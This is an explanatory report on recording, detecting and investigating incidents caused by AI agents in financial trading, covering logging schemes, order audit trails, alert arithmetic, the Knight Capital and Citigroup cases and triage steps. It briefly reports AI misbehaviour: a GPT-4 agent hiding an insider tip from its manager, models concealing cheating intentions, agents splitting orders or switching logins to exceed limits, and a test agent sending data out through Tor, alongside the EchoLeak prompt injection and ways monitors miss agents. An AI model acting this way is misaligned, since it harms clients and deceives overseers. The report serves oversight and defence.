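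The exchange receives the same four orders under all three explanations, but each explanation needs a different fix. The explanations can also combine, because under the framework cognitive errors result from system and contextual factors. For instance, an agent may misread a status message because the message was ambiguous and its training had no similar example.

The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot misclassified the hidden text as the user's request or classified it as malicious and followed it anyway. The case is good evidence that public accounts leave out information an investigator needs, but it can't show that the full records would have settled the question, since the researchers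 did not have them.

### The list from 23 experts

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed scheme, with 17 elements in three groups. The scheme draws on input from 23 experts in universities and industry.

| Group | What to record |
|---|---|
| The agent and the path it took | Messages between agent and user; reasoning text; source and version of outside data; data the agent read and wrote; autonomy allowed by design; autonomy it actually exercised |
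| What the agent could do | Boundaries of trust; tools available; tools used, with exact commands and replies; actions on the operating system; identity the agent acted under; chain of delegation from whoever started the task; authentication tokens (digital passes) |
| Systems of several agents | Planned arrangement of agents; agents that actually took part; protocols that coordinated them; messages between them |

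The scheme repeatedly calls for both an agent's design and a record of what it did. For a trading agent, the anomaly is often a difference between the two. For example, a firm's design might require a person to approve any order above €100,000. If the log shows that an agent split a €300,000 purchase into four orders of €75,000, the agent exercised more autonomy than the firm meant to give it, although it broke no technical limit.

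The scheme puts more emphasis on agents' memory than the earlier framework did. An agent that wrongly notes in March that a client will accept any price may act on that note in June. Under the scheme, firms would therefore record changes to memory in a tamper-resistant form and keep a full copy of any memory the agent can write to. The paper also points out that when an agent operates a website, its logs may show a click at a position on the screen, while the reviewer needs to know that the click confirmed a sale. Translating such logs into descriptions of what the agent did remains a research problem.

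Pustozerova and colleagues wrote the scheme for attacks on agents, but they expect its description of the agent could also be used when the agent itself caused the incident. The contributors advised on their own fields and did not endorse every part. Nobody has yet shown that all 17 elements are necessary, and the paper leaves open which should be mandatory. A firm that can't record them all should probably start with the tool calls, the identity and the chain of delegation, because these show what the agent did and on whose authority.

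### When four firms hold the evidence

In the example, the asset manager is the deployer. It may rent the model from a developer and send its orders through a broker to an exchange. In that case, each of the four would hold part of the record.

| Firm | What it holds | What it would hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's inputs, reasoning text and outputs, if it hosts the model and still has them; model versions and changes | The text that reached the model before each order, what the model wrote, and the exact version |
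| Deployer | The mandate, system prompt, scaffolding logs, agent's memory, approvals and blocked orders | The instruction to buy 20,000 shares, the broker's replies as they arrived, and the blocked fifth order |
| Broker | The client's identity, the login behind each order, its own checks and replies | The four orders it received and the four replies it sent |
| Venue | Every order, change, cancellation and trade, with times and the broker's codes | The four orders, the resulting trades and the prices around them |

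An investigator can find the fault by following the broker's reply from firm to firm. If the broker sent an error message for an order it had accepted, the fault began with the broker. If it sent a confirmation that reached the scaffolding but not the model, the scaffolding lost it. If the model received the confirmation, the agent misread or ignored it. The deployer should log the broker's order number next to the tool call that produced the order, so that the investigator can match the entries.

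A financial regulator can demand records from the broker, the venue and usually the asset manager. It has less direct power over the developer, because developers are not normally financial firms. Even a deployer with a contractual right to the developer's records may get less than it expects. Some developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved customers agreements under which they store none of the customer's data by default, as Ezell and colleagues note. A firm that signs such an agreement to protect its clients' secrets has to do all the logging itself.

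### How order records identify an algorithm

EU investment firms must report their trades to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. The report identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to trade and the one that decided how to execute the trade. The firm creates its own identifier for each algorithm. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, the identifier must be unique to one set of code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reassign it to another algorithm. Trading venues keep similar records for every order. These are essential in a spoofing case because transaction reports don't include orders that the trader cancels before they trade.

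A regulator can use the code to find everything one algorithm did, but the code doesn't show whether the algorithm is a simple rule or an agent running on a language model. The regulator also may not learn that the firm has replaced the model, because the firm largely decides what counts as a new algorithm.

Retail agents are even harder to see. The field for the trading decision covers only decisions the firm makes for its own account or under a mandate to manage a client's money. When a customer connects an outside agent to her account, the agent's decision counts as hers, so the broker reports her as the buyer and leaves that field empty.

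In the United States, brokers and exchanges send order data to the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered them to build after the crash of May 2010. It covers shares and listed options, and records when a firm received, routed, changed, cancelled or executed an order, with codes for the firm and the account. Regulators can follow one order across several firms, even if it never traded. The trail has no field for the AI model and no equivalent of the EU's code for the algorithm that made the decision. In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers, so a regulator that finds an odd pattern has to ask the broker who is behind it. Robinhood keeps customers' agents in separate accounts, so it could tell the regulator that an agent was trading, which the audit trail alone would not show.

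Both systems are meant to identify the person or firm responsible for an order, which can be done without the model's name. The name would be more useful for studying joint effects, such as whether agents that stopped quoting at the same moment all ran on one model. Regulators could get much of this benefit without a new field if each firm kept a dated list of the models, versions and system prompts behind its algorithm codes.

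### Proposals for agent identifiers

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers that would work beyond financial markets. Each identifier would belong to an agent instance, one running copy of an agent with its own user, history, memory and tools. The identifier would link to certified facts about the instance, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy its user has authorised.

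A separate step, identity binding, would tie the instance to a person or company by verifying their identity and then attaching it to the agent or its actions. The identity doesn't have to be public. The paper compares this to a licence plate, which links a car to its driver through a registry.

Brokers already know who their customers are, because the law requires them to verify this. But a broker may not know that an agent placed an order, since an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer. Giving each agent its own credential, which the broker can revoke, would solve this for agents whose users cooperate.

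Tracing who runs an agent is harder on the open internet. An identifier might have told the student who caught AISI's test agent whom to contact, but an agent that can run its own accounts, as that one did, can leave its identifier off them. Identifying data is often easy to strip out, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and an identifier helps only if other parties recognise it. Government guidance from May 2026 addresses this by having operators keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse access to any not on it, according to TechInformed. A company can enforce that on its own systems, but a public website would also need a way to tell unregistered agents from people.

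*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), from the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), recommends that lawmakers require more reliable attribution of agents and specify what data developers must preserve. The case for these requirements is strongest for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. Alan Chan of GovAI co-wrote the paper on identifiers and the framework for analysing incidents, so these three works do not independently support one another.

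Official standards are at an early stage. NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026, and a security executive quoted by IT Brew said the government's efforts were "barely starting".

### The price of a full record

The most serious drawback of complete logs is the loss of privacy. A retail customer may tell her agent about her debts, her divorce or her health to explain how much risk she can take, and the log keeps all of it. EU data protection law requires firms to hold no more personal data than they need. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop raised the conflict between preserving prompts for investigators and protecting what the prompts contain. NIST plans to revisit its guidance on logs but has set no deadline.

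Logs can also expose trade secrets, because a trading agent's system prompt and reasoning trace may describe the firm's strategy. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could even provoke an incident to force secrets into a compulsory report. The firm can reduce both risks by tightly restricting access to the full log and disclosing only what a case requires, but a thief who got into the log would still get everything in it.

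Storing text is probably the smallest difficulty. A million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, take up about 4 megabytes. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts produced that much every day, a year of logs would fill about 220 terabytes, which a large broker can afford to store. Screenshots from agents that operate websites take up far more space, and the firm also has to pay people to search and protect its records.

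It is less certain that the reasoning trace is worth recording, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its action. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports that models shown example questions whose correct answer was always option A then chose A more often, and hardly ever mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Newer models do better but are still unreliable. In tests by Anthropic in 2025, when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI researchers also found that penalising a model during training for writing about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

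Even so, reasoning text can be the best evidence in a case. In the 2023 insider dealing experiment, GPT-4 discussed the tip in its private reasoning but hid it from its manager. A reviewer who had both the reasoning and what GPT-4 told the manager would have caught the lie. Reasoning that describes something improper therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but an agent may have acted improperly even if its reasoning shows no sign of it. The tool calls and orders are still the more reliable record of what the agent did.

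### How long records must last

| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation | Order and transaction data at investment firms; order data at venues | 5 years |
| US SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' order tickets and business communications | 3 years |
| US SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' daily records of trades | 6 years |
| US SEC Rule 613 | Data in the Consolidated Audit Trail | 5 years |
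| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | 6 months |

The AI Act's six-month retention period will apply to few trading agents, because its list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring and some insurance but not trading. The duties for high-risk uses also don't start until December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues add that six months may be too short to notice an attack that develops slowly. The financial rules require longer retention, but they predate agents and do not mention prompts or reasoning traces. Some of that material may count as data relating to an order or as a business communication, but it is unclear how much.

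A regulator could therefore find an order from four years ago but no record that explains it. In 2025, Anthropic deleted business customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days by default. A false tip that Anthropic's own model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, so a customer whose agent did something similar could not count on Anthropic still having the log.

Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period for keeping records, which firms extend when an investigation needs it, with longer periods for agents that help with financial decisions or can spend money. A firm running a trading agent could reasonably keep tool calls and approvals for as long as it keeps the orders they produced. Prompts and reasoning are more private, so the firm could delete them sooner, perhaps after a year, unless an alert or a complaint concerns them.

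## Detecting unusual actions and raising alerts

A firm that logs everything its agents do will never read most of the logs, so software has to pick out the few actions a person should look at. It can check each action against a fixed limit, compare it with what the agent or similar agents usually do, or have a second AI model read the agent's record. Each method misses some unusual actions that another would catch.

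### Fixed limits

A fixed limit is a number or list the firm sets in advance. For example, a firm might bar an agent from placing an order above €100,000, spending more than €1 million in a day, or trading with anyone who isn't on a list of permitted counterparties. The check sits between the agent and the market, so it works the same way however strangely the model behaves. Where such limits don't adequately contain a model, FMSB suggests adding controls that look for unexpected results.

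Banks distinguish between hard blocks, which stop an order and can't be overridden by a trader, and soft blocks, which only warn the trader and can be overridden. If an agent can dismiss a soft block by itself, the block is little more than a note in the log, so a person should have to release the order. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes what FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has found at its member firms. It recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

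A limit restricts only the quantity it measures. The agent that split a €300,000 purchase into four smaller orders would pass a limit on the size of each order, although a limit on the daily total could stop it. FINRA found that some firms never reviewed their separate controls together, so a customer could send too many messages across different connections without anyone counting the total. Other firms exempted certain types of order from their price checks, or had no procedure for restoring a limit after temporarily raising it.

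Even well-chosen limits can't reveal what an order is for. A spoofing order of a permitted size, in a permitted share, passes them all.

### Comparison with the past and with peers

The second method detects behaviour that is unusual for a particular agent. Suppose an agent has averaged *m* = 200 orders a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of *s* = 40. If it sends *x* orders today, its score is *z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s*. A firm that raises an alert at a score of 3 would do so on any day with at least 320 orders. If the agent sent 2,000 orders in a day, its score would be 45.

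Comparing an agent's actions with its own past behavior can catch problems that nobody thought to set a limit for, but it needs a history, which a new agent doesn't have. When the firm replaces the model behind an agent, the old history may no longer be a good guide. An agent that has placed and cancelled large orders since its first day looks normal compared with its own past. Slow changes are also hard to see if the firm keeps updating the average used for comparison.

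Busy markets cause false alerts. On the day of an election result, an agent may trade three times as much as usual for good reasons. Comparing it with similar agents on the same day removes many of these alerts, because the others are busy too. But if they all run on the same faulty model, the comparison hides the fault. Nor can any single firm's comparison show the joint effects of several firms' agents.

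The number of alerts also grows with the number of agents. Suppose a broker takes one measurement a day from each of 150,000 agent accounts, about as many as Robinhood had in September, and the measurements follow a normal distribution. An alert set at three standard deviations from the mean in either direction would go off about 400 times a day even if nothing were wrong. The real number would probably be higher, because trading data contain more extreme values than a normal distribution and a broker would measure more than one thing.

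### A second model that reads the record

A second model can compare an action with the instruction behind it. When the customer asked only for a warning about her portfolio, the agent made a small sale at a fair price, which would pass most limits and look ordinary beside other sales. A model that reads both her instruction and the sale can detect that she never asked for a sale.

OpenAI uses this method on the coding agents its staff use. In the system it described in 2026, its GPT-5.4 Thinking model read each whole session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The model assigned each session a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the session ending and passed suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief Australia. OpenAI hopes eventually to check actions before the agent carries them out.

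A monitor of this kind can use only what was recorded. If a customer approved a trade by phone and nobody logged the call, the monitor has no evidence of the approval. The agent's written reasoning may also not show why it acted. If the monitor and the agent run on the same model, they may share blind spots. An OpenAI researcher said the company therefore checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models. A capable agent may also act in ways the monitor misses.

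The table applies the three methods to examples from earlier sections.

| Action | Fixed limits | Comparison | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends an order for 20,000 shares four times | Catch it if they cover duplicates or the daily total | Catches it if the agent rarely repeats orders | Should catch it, because the instruction was to buy once |
| The agent sells shares when the customer asked for a warning | Miss it if the agent has permission to sell | Probably misses it | Should catch it |
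| The agent places large orders and cancels them within seconds | Miss it unless they cap cancellations | Catches it unless the agent has always done this | May catch it, especially if the reasoning mentions the purpose |
| The agent buys shares after reading about a merger in the bank's email | Miss it unless the bank has barred trading in the company | Catches it only if the trade is unusual | Catches it if the record includes the email |

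The second model does best in this table, assuming the record is complete and the monitor judges well. But it is the slowest of the three as OpenAI runs it. A size limit can stop an order before it reaches the market, while a review up to half an hour after the session can only help with the report.

### What EU and US trading rules require

Financial firms already have to use the first method and parts of the second. The main EU rules for algorithmic trading firms are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589. The UK kept them after leaving the EU, and its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), publishes the UK text. The FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) requires firms to run controls at several points in the life of an order.

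Software must check each order's price, value and size before the order leaves the firm, and must cap the number of messages the firm sends to the market. The firm must also limit how many times a strategy can run. Once a strategy reaches that limit, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. With a limit of two, the agent that sent the same order four times would have bought 40,000 shares instead of 80,000.

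The trader in charge of a trading algorithm and a risk control function that doesn't answer to that trader must both monitor the algorithm in real time for signs of disorderly trading. Their monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The firm must then act as soon as possible, withdrawing from the market in an orderly way if necessary.

Surveillance for market manipulation can take longer. A separate automated system must cover all the firm's orders and trades, including those of its clients, and have alerts ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if part of the process is manual. It must also be able to replay the orders, which is essential for detecting spoofing because a cancelled purchase looks suspicious only beside the sale it helped. Staff pass anything doubtful to the compliance department, which may send the regulator a suspicious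 transaction and order report (STOR).

The firm must also have what the regulation calls "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue. To do this, it must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so it should be able to stop one agent and leave the others running. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades or stop an agent from sending emails or moving money if it has the access to do so. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop wanted more work on revoking agents' credentials.

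In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or provide it to others. The rule requires them to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they appear to duplicate an earlier order. The broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

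The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for customers that are registered brokers. A retail broker therefore can't leave the limits to the developer of a customer's agent. Unlike the European rule, the US rule sets no time limit for alerts and doesn't require a kill function.

Both sets of rules deal mainly with orders and trades. Neither explicitly requires a firm to check what an agent read or wrote before it traded, which is the evidence a second model would use.

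### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a large broker's agents take 2,000,000 actions a day, and 20 of them are worth reporting. A detector that catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 19 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones each day.

It finds 19 of the 20. But it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 1,999,980 actions, or about 2,000, so the reviewers receive about 2,019 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real. At ten minutes each, reading one day's alerts takes about 336 hours, a full day's work for 42 people.

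The detector is 950 times more likely to flag a reportable action than an ordinary one (0.95/0.001). That sounds impressive, but there are about 100,000 ordinary actions for every reportable one, so false alerts still outnumber real ones by about 105 to 1. In general, if a share *p* of actions is reportable, and the detector catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

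*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching more of the 20 hardly changes this, because even if the detector caught all of them, about 99% of its alerts would still be false. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of ordinary actions instead of 0.1%, there would be only 200 false alerts, and almost 9% of all alerts would be real.

Adding a second filter may be easier than building a detector that good. Suppose the filter keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 2% of the false ones.

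| Stage | Reportable | Ordinary | Share that are reportable | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 20 | 1,999,980 | 0.001% | Impractical |
| Alerts from the detector | 19 | About 2,000 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| Alerts left by the filter | About 17 | About 40 | 30% | 9.5 hours |

Two people can now do the work of 42. They are also likely to read alerts more carefully when nearly one in three is real than when almost none are.

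Each day, the detector misses one of the 20 reportable actions and the filter discards roughly two of the 19 that the detector caught, so the firm now misses about three instead of one. Over 250 trading days, the filter would discard some 475 reportable actions that the firm's own system had flagged, and a regulator might well ask why the firm ignored them.

The firm can estimate how many real alerts it loses by having someone read a random sample of those the filter discards. A reviewer who reads 20 a day would find a real one about every 50 days. The case that the detector missed is far harder to find, since it is among almost 2,000,000 actions that never produced an alert.

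The filter works this well only if it uses different evidence from the detector. If both use order size, the filter will repeat most of the detector's mistakes. A second model that reads the instruction could be a good filter for alerts from fixed limits, and it would read about 2,000 records a day instead of 2,000,000.

The arithmetic also treats every action as a separate event, but one fault can set off hundreds of alerts within seconds. Grouping related alerts saves reviewers time. The system should also show the total effect of the actions, which reviewers could miss if they read the alerts one at a time.

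### Alert figures from banks and AI developers

Firms seldom publish how many of their trade surveillance alerts turn out to be false. The European rules require a yearly review of the surveillance system, including how well it limits false alerts and missed cases, but they don't set an acceptable rate for either.

The closest large figure comes from money laundering controls. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, reported that the banks it surveyed had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. The share of useful alerts may have been higher than 4%, because one report can cover several alerts. It may also have been lower, because a bank can file a report about something that turns out to be innocent. The institute was arguing for changes to the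 rules, so it had an interest in showing how much work they caused. Money laundering alerts mostly concern payments, so the figure for trade surveillance could be quite different.

OpenAI said that its monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. Thirty million sessions over 150 days, for example, would be 200,000 a day. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, people would have 200 false alerts to read each day. That is far fewer than in the broker example, partly because the monitor judges whole sessions, which can each contain many actions.

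The coverage figure is for coding agents that OpenAI's employees use, so it isn't direct evidence about customers' agents or about trading. It also excludes training and evaluation runs, where the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions happened.

Coverage also doesn't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI said the monitor caught everything employees had reported on their own, and more. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison can't show how much misbehaviour both they and the monitor missed. A better test would plant known cases of misbehaviour among ordinary sessions and count how many the monitor finds.

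Automated monitors miss a good deal in other settings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. The figure covers cloud service faults in general, which may be easier or harder to detect than an agent exceeding its mandate. Still, it is a good reason for a broker to give customers and staff a simple way to report odd actions by an agent, and to treat their reports as seriously as automated alerts.

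### Knight Capital and the 97 emails

An accurate alert is useless if nobody acts on it. Two well-documented cases come from ordinary trading software, with no AI agent involved.

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. In July 2012 it installed new code in the system that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, so that server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg was also broken, because an earlier change had disconnected the counter it used to detect when an order was complete.

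At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending automated emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records that it sent 97 of them to a group of staff before trading opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived and did not act on them.

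The faulty server also handled 212 customer orders that Knight had received before the market opened. Once trading began, it kept sending new orders to fill them long after they were complete. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC's press release reports 4 million orders, but its formal order reports millions of orders and 4 million trades.

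Senior staff could see the unwanted shares piling up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. The screen they used didn't show the limit or raise an alert when the account passed it, and nothing connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. Knight also had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair this one while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

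The emails would have counted as true alerts in the arithmetic above. They failed because they went to people who had no particular duty to read them. The SEC found that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the losses. A firm that adds an AI agent to its systems may find that its existing software already produces such messages, and it needs to decide which of them should go to someone who can stop the agent.

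### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what each control then did.

The value shown on the screen might have revealed the mistake, but the price feed behind it was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on.

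A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every soft block with one click. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket, but $196 billion went on to the next system. That system rejected another $7 billion, began to sell the rest in small pieces, and automatically suspended most of the orders as they ran. The trader cancelled everything 14 minutes after the first orders, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of continental European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the start.

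The monitoring staff did no better. In the first six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on a screen. The usual team had handed monitoring to another desk that morning because of staff leave. Staff there were busy calling colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling, and they didn't escalate the alerts.

A separate team's monitoring system filtered out all but eight of the 284 alerts. The team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. The case shows the risk of adding a second filter, since this one kept only about 3% of the alerts, while the filter in the arithmetic kept 90% of the real ones. Eight alerts might still have been enough if they had shown the size of the whole basket, but they left out most of its value.

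The trader finally noticed the problem when checking a risk screen at 09:07. The screen should have shown that the desk would gain if share prices rose, but it showed an $800 million bet against European shares that was growing quickly. This simple comparison of the expected and actual positions revealed the problem after hundreds of warnings had failed to do so.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA, which supervises UK banks, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). Much of the FCA's criticism concerns limits. The bank's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but nobody had introduced it in London. Another control suspended orders in a share whose price had moved by more than a set threshold. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic unsettled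 markets, and had never reviewed the change.

An AI agent could make the same kind of mistake faster, with no trader to check the risk screen afterwards. If the agent were allowed to click through pop-ups, 711 soft warnings would protect the firm no better than they did in London. A hard block on the total value would have stopped the whole basket before any order reached the market, whether a person or an agent had typed the number. Citigroup added such a block, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the error.

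## Triage inside the firm

At Knight and Citigroup, the people who received the warnings either had no duty to read them or were busy with something else. A firm can avoid this by deciding in advance who reviews an alert, what that person may stop, and when to tell someone outside the firm. The reviewers then have to decide whether to stop the agent and what evidence to save. They also have to determine what caused the action, how severe it was, whether similar agents are doing the same, and whether the firm must report it. If the firm doesn't report it, someone has to write down why.

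### The federal practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is the most complete official procedure. It sets out ten practices in five stages, and the last column of the table adapts them to a firm that runs trading agents.

| Stage | Practices | What a trading firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisation | Give each agent only the access its task needs; rehearse a shutdown; agree on severity scores |
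| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protecting the monitors | Define what each agent may do; plant decoy accounts that no authorised agent would touch |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Save logs and blocked actions; pause similar agents; revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Checks before a restart | Replay the event to confirm that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell those affected; file compulsory reports first, then offer voluntary ones |

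The practices are voluntary and mainly concern training and evaluation, so a broker can't follow all of them. For example, it can't preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model it rents. Still, the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become the benchmark for reasonable conduct. If the lawyers are right, a client who sues over an agent's trades may ask why the broker ignored the practices.

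The TechRadar piece argues that the practices serve laboratories better than the outsiders their agents affect. About half of the incidents its author counts reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects that the monitoring practice omits logins and access tokens, which a deployed agent uses for most of its work. The shutdown practice calls for a laboratory to revoke only the credentials it controls, so an affected company has to find and cancel the rest.

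His criticism is largely fair. The agencies do ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it only passed through them, and to share timelines and transcripts with those affected. But the document is voluntary, so this helps outsiders only if the developer follows it, and it gives outsiders no procedure of their own.

### Stop the agent and save the evidence

For example, an asset manager might use an agent that converts a fund's dollars into euros and is allowed to sell at most $5 million a day. At 10:14, an alert shows that the agent has sold $9 million by using two logins, each with its own limit.

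The reviewer first has to choose how much to stop. Blocking the agent's new orders and cancelling its open ones takes seconds. Shutting down every agent on the desk could do more harm than the excess sale, because another agent may have bought shares and not yet made the trade that offsets their risk. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend whole systems unnecessarily when they can't tell how far an incident reaches. A sensible default is to block only that agent, give its unfinished trades to a person, and widen the stop if the evidence calls for it.

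Software should stop a failing agent before staff step in. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. The agencies also recommend a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, The Vanguard USA reports. For example, a trading firm could block an agent's orders whenever the agent's log stops recording. Staff also need to know who has the authority to take further action. Most incident policies name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment, according to a summary of NIST's general guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

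People can respond quickly to unusual activity. In AISI's July test, monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team contained the incident within an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*.

Stopping an agent may not be enough if its credentials still work. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article, sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, that cites OpenCode as an example. In October 2026 OpenCode told some users that their keys to outside AI services had leaked, and users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Users had to cancel each key with the service that issued it. A firm therefore needs to list in advance every key its agents hold and who can cancel it.

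A shutdown can erase the agent's temporary memory, so the reviewer should block its orders, copy its memory and permissions, and then shut it down. An engineer may correct the second login's limit within hours, and without a copy of the permissions, the firm would then have no proof of what the agent could do at 10:14.

The developer's copy of the evidence can disappear too. OpenAI's published default is to keep API logs for 30 days, according to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026). On the first day, the firm should ask the developer to preserve its records, because they may be gone before a six-week review ends.

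### Find the cause

One of four possible explanations for the excess sale is that someone instructed the agent to make it. For instance, the portfolio manager may have raised the limit by phone. If the manager confirms this and had the authority to raise the limit, the reviewer can close the alert. If the manager instead told the agent to use the second login to get round the limit, the firm has a problem with an employee.

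An attacker may have planted an instruction in something the agent read. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises comments that companies and researchers sent to NIST, identifies this kind of prompt injection as the threat respondents agree on most. Some respondents cited attacks that got past a model's defences more than 90% of the time. Those attackers adapted their methods to the defences, so the figure isn't a rate for everyday use, but it is a good reason to search the emails, files and web pages the agent read for text addressed to it.

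The software may be faulty. If the firm's system counted sales by login instead of by agent, and a technician had set the agent up to alternate between two logins, the agent may never have reached a limit.

Otherwise the agent probably acted on its own. The best evidence would be a log showing that an order was rejected at $5 million under the first login and that the agent then switched to the second. But the reviewer reaches this explanation partly by ruling out the other three, so they should be less confident in it.

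Replaying the task in a copy of the system with no connection to the market can help, but a few normal replays prove little. If the agent takes an action with probability *p* in each replay, the chance of not seeing it in *n* replays is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an action that happens 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that 20 replays would all look normal. The firm would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once.

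Reviewers will often want a model to read the logs for them. BeyondTrust counted 1.28 million commands by coding agents in four weeks, about ten for every request, according to Lebanon24. The federal practices recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them, to avoid shared blind spots.

BeyondTrust's expert points out that an investigator usually has the agent's identity, permissions and list of actions long before anyone knows why it acted. These facts are enough to grade the event, and often to report it.

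### Grade the severity and check similar agents

NIST, NSA and CISA ask firms to set up severity scoring but list the design of the scores as future work. The grid below is an unofficial illustration, and a firm would have to choose its own amounts and times.

| Level | Market example | Response inside the firm | Reports and notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | An agent that may only ask for bond prices sends three orders, and the firm's limit blocks them all | A risk officer reviews the record within two working days and removes the permission | Usually none; a voluntary near-miss report if other firms use the same software |
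| 2. Moderate | A customer asks for a warning, but her agent sells €4,000 of her shares at a fair price | Compliance staff pause the agent the same day, put her account right and look for other cases | Tell the customer and the developer; check every reporting trigger |
| 3. Serious | An agent repeatedly places large buy orders, sells at the higher price and cancels the purchases | The firm blocks the agent at once, and the head of compliance takes over within hours | In the EU or UK, a STOR as soon as there is reasonable suspicion; elsewhere, the local equivalent |
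| 4. Critical | After a model update, hundreds of agents sell the same share, and its price falls 10% before the exchange halts trading | Senior managers take charge within the hour, contain the affected agents and bring in outside investigators | Phone the regulator and the exchange immediately; follow up in writing the same day; alert the developer |

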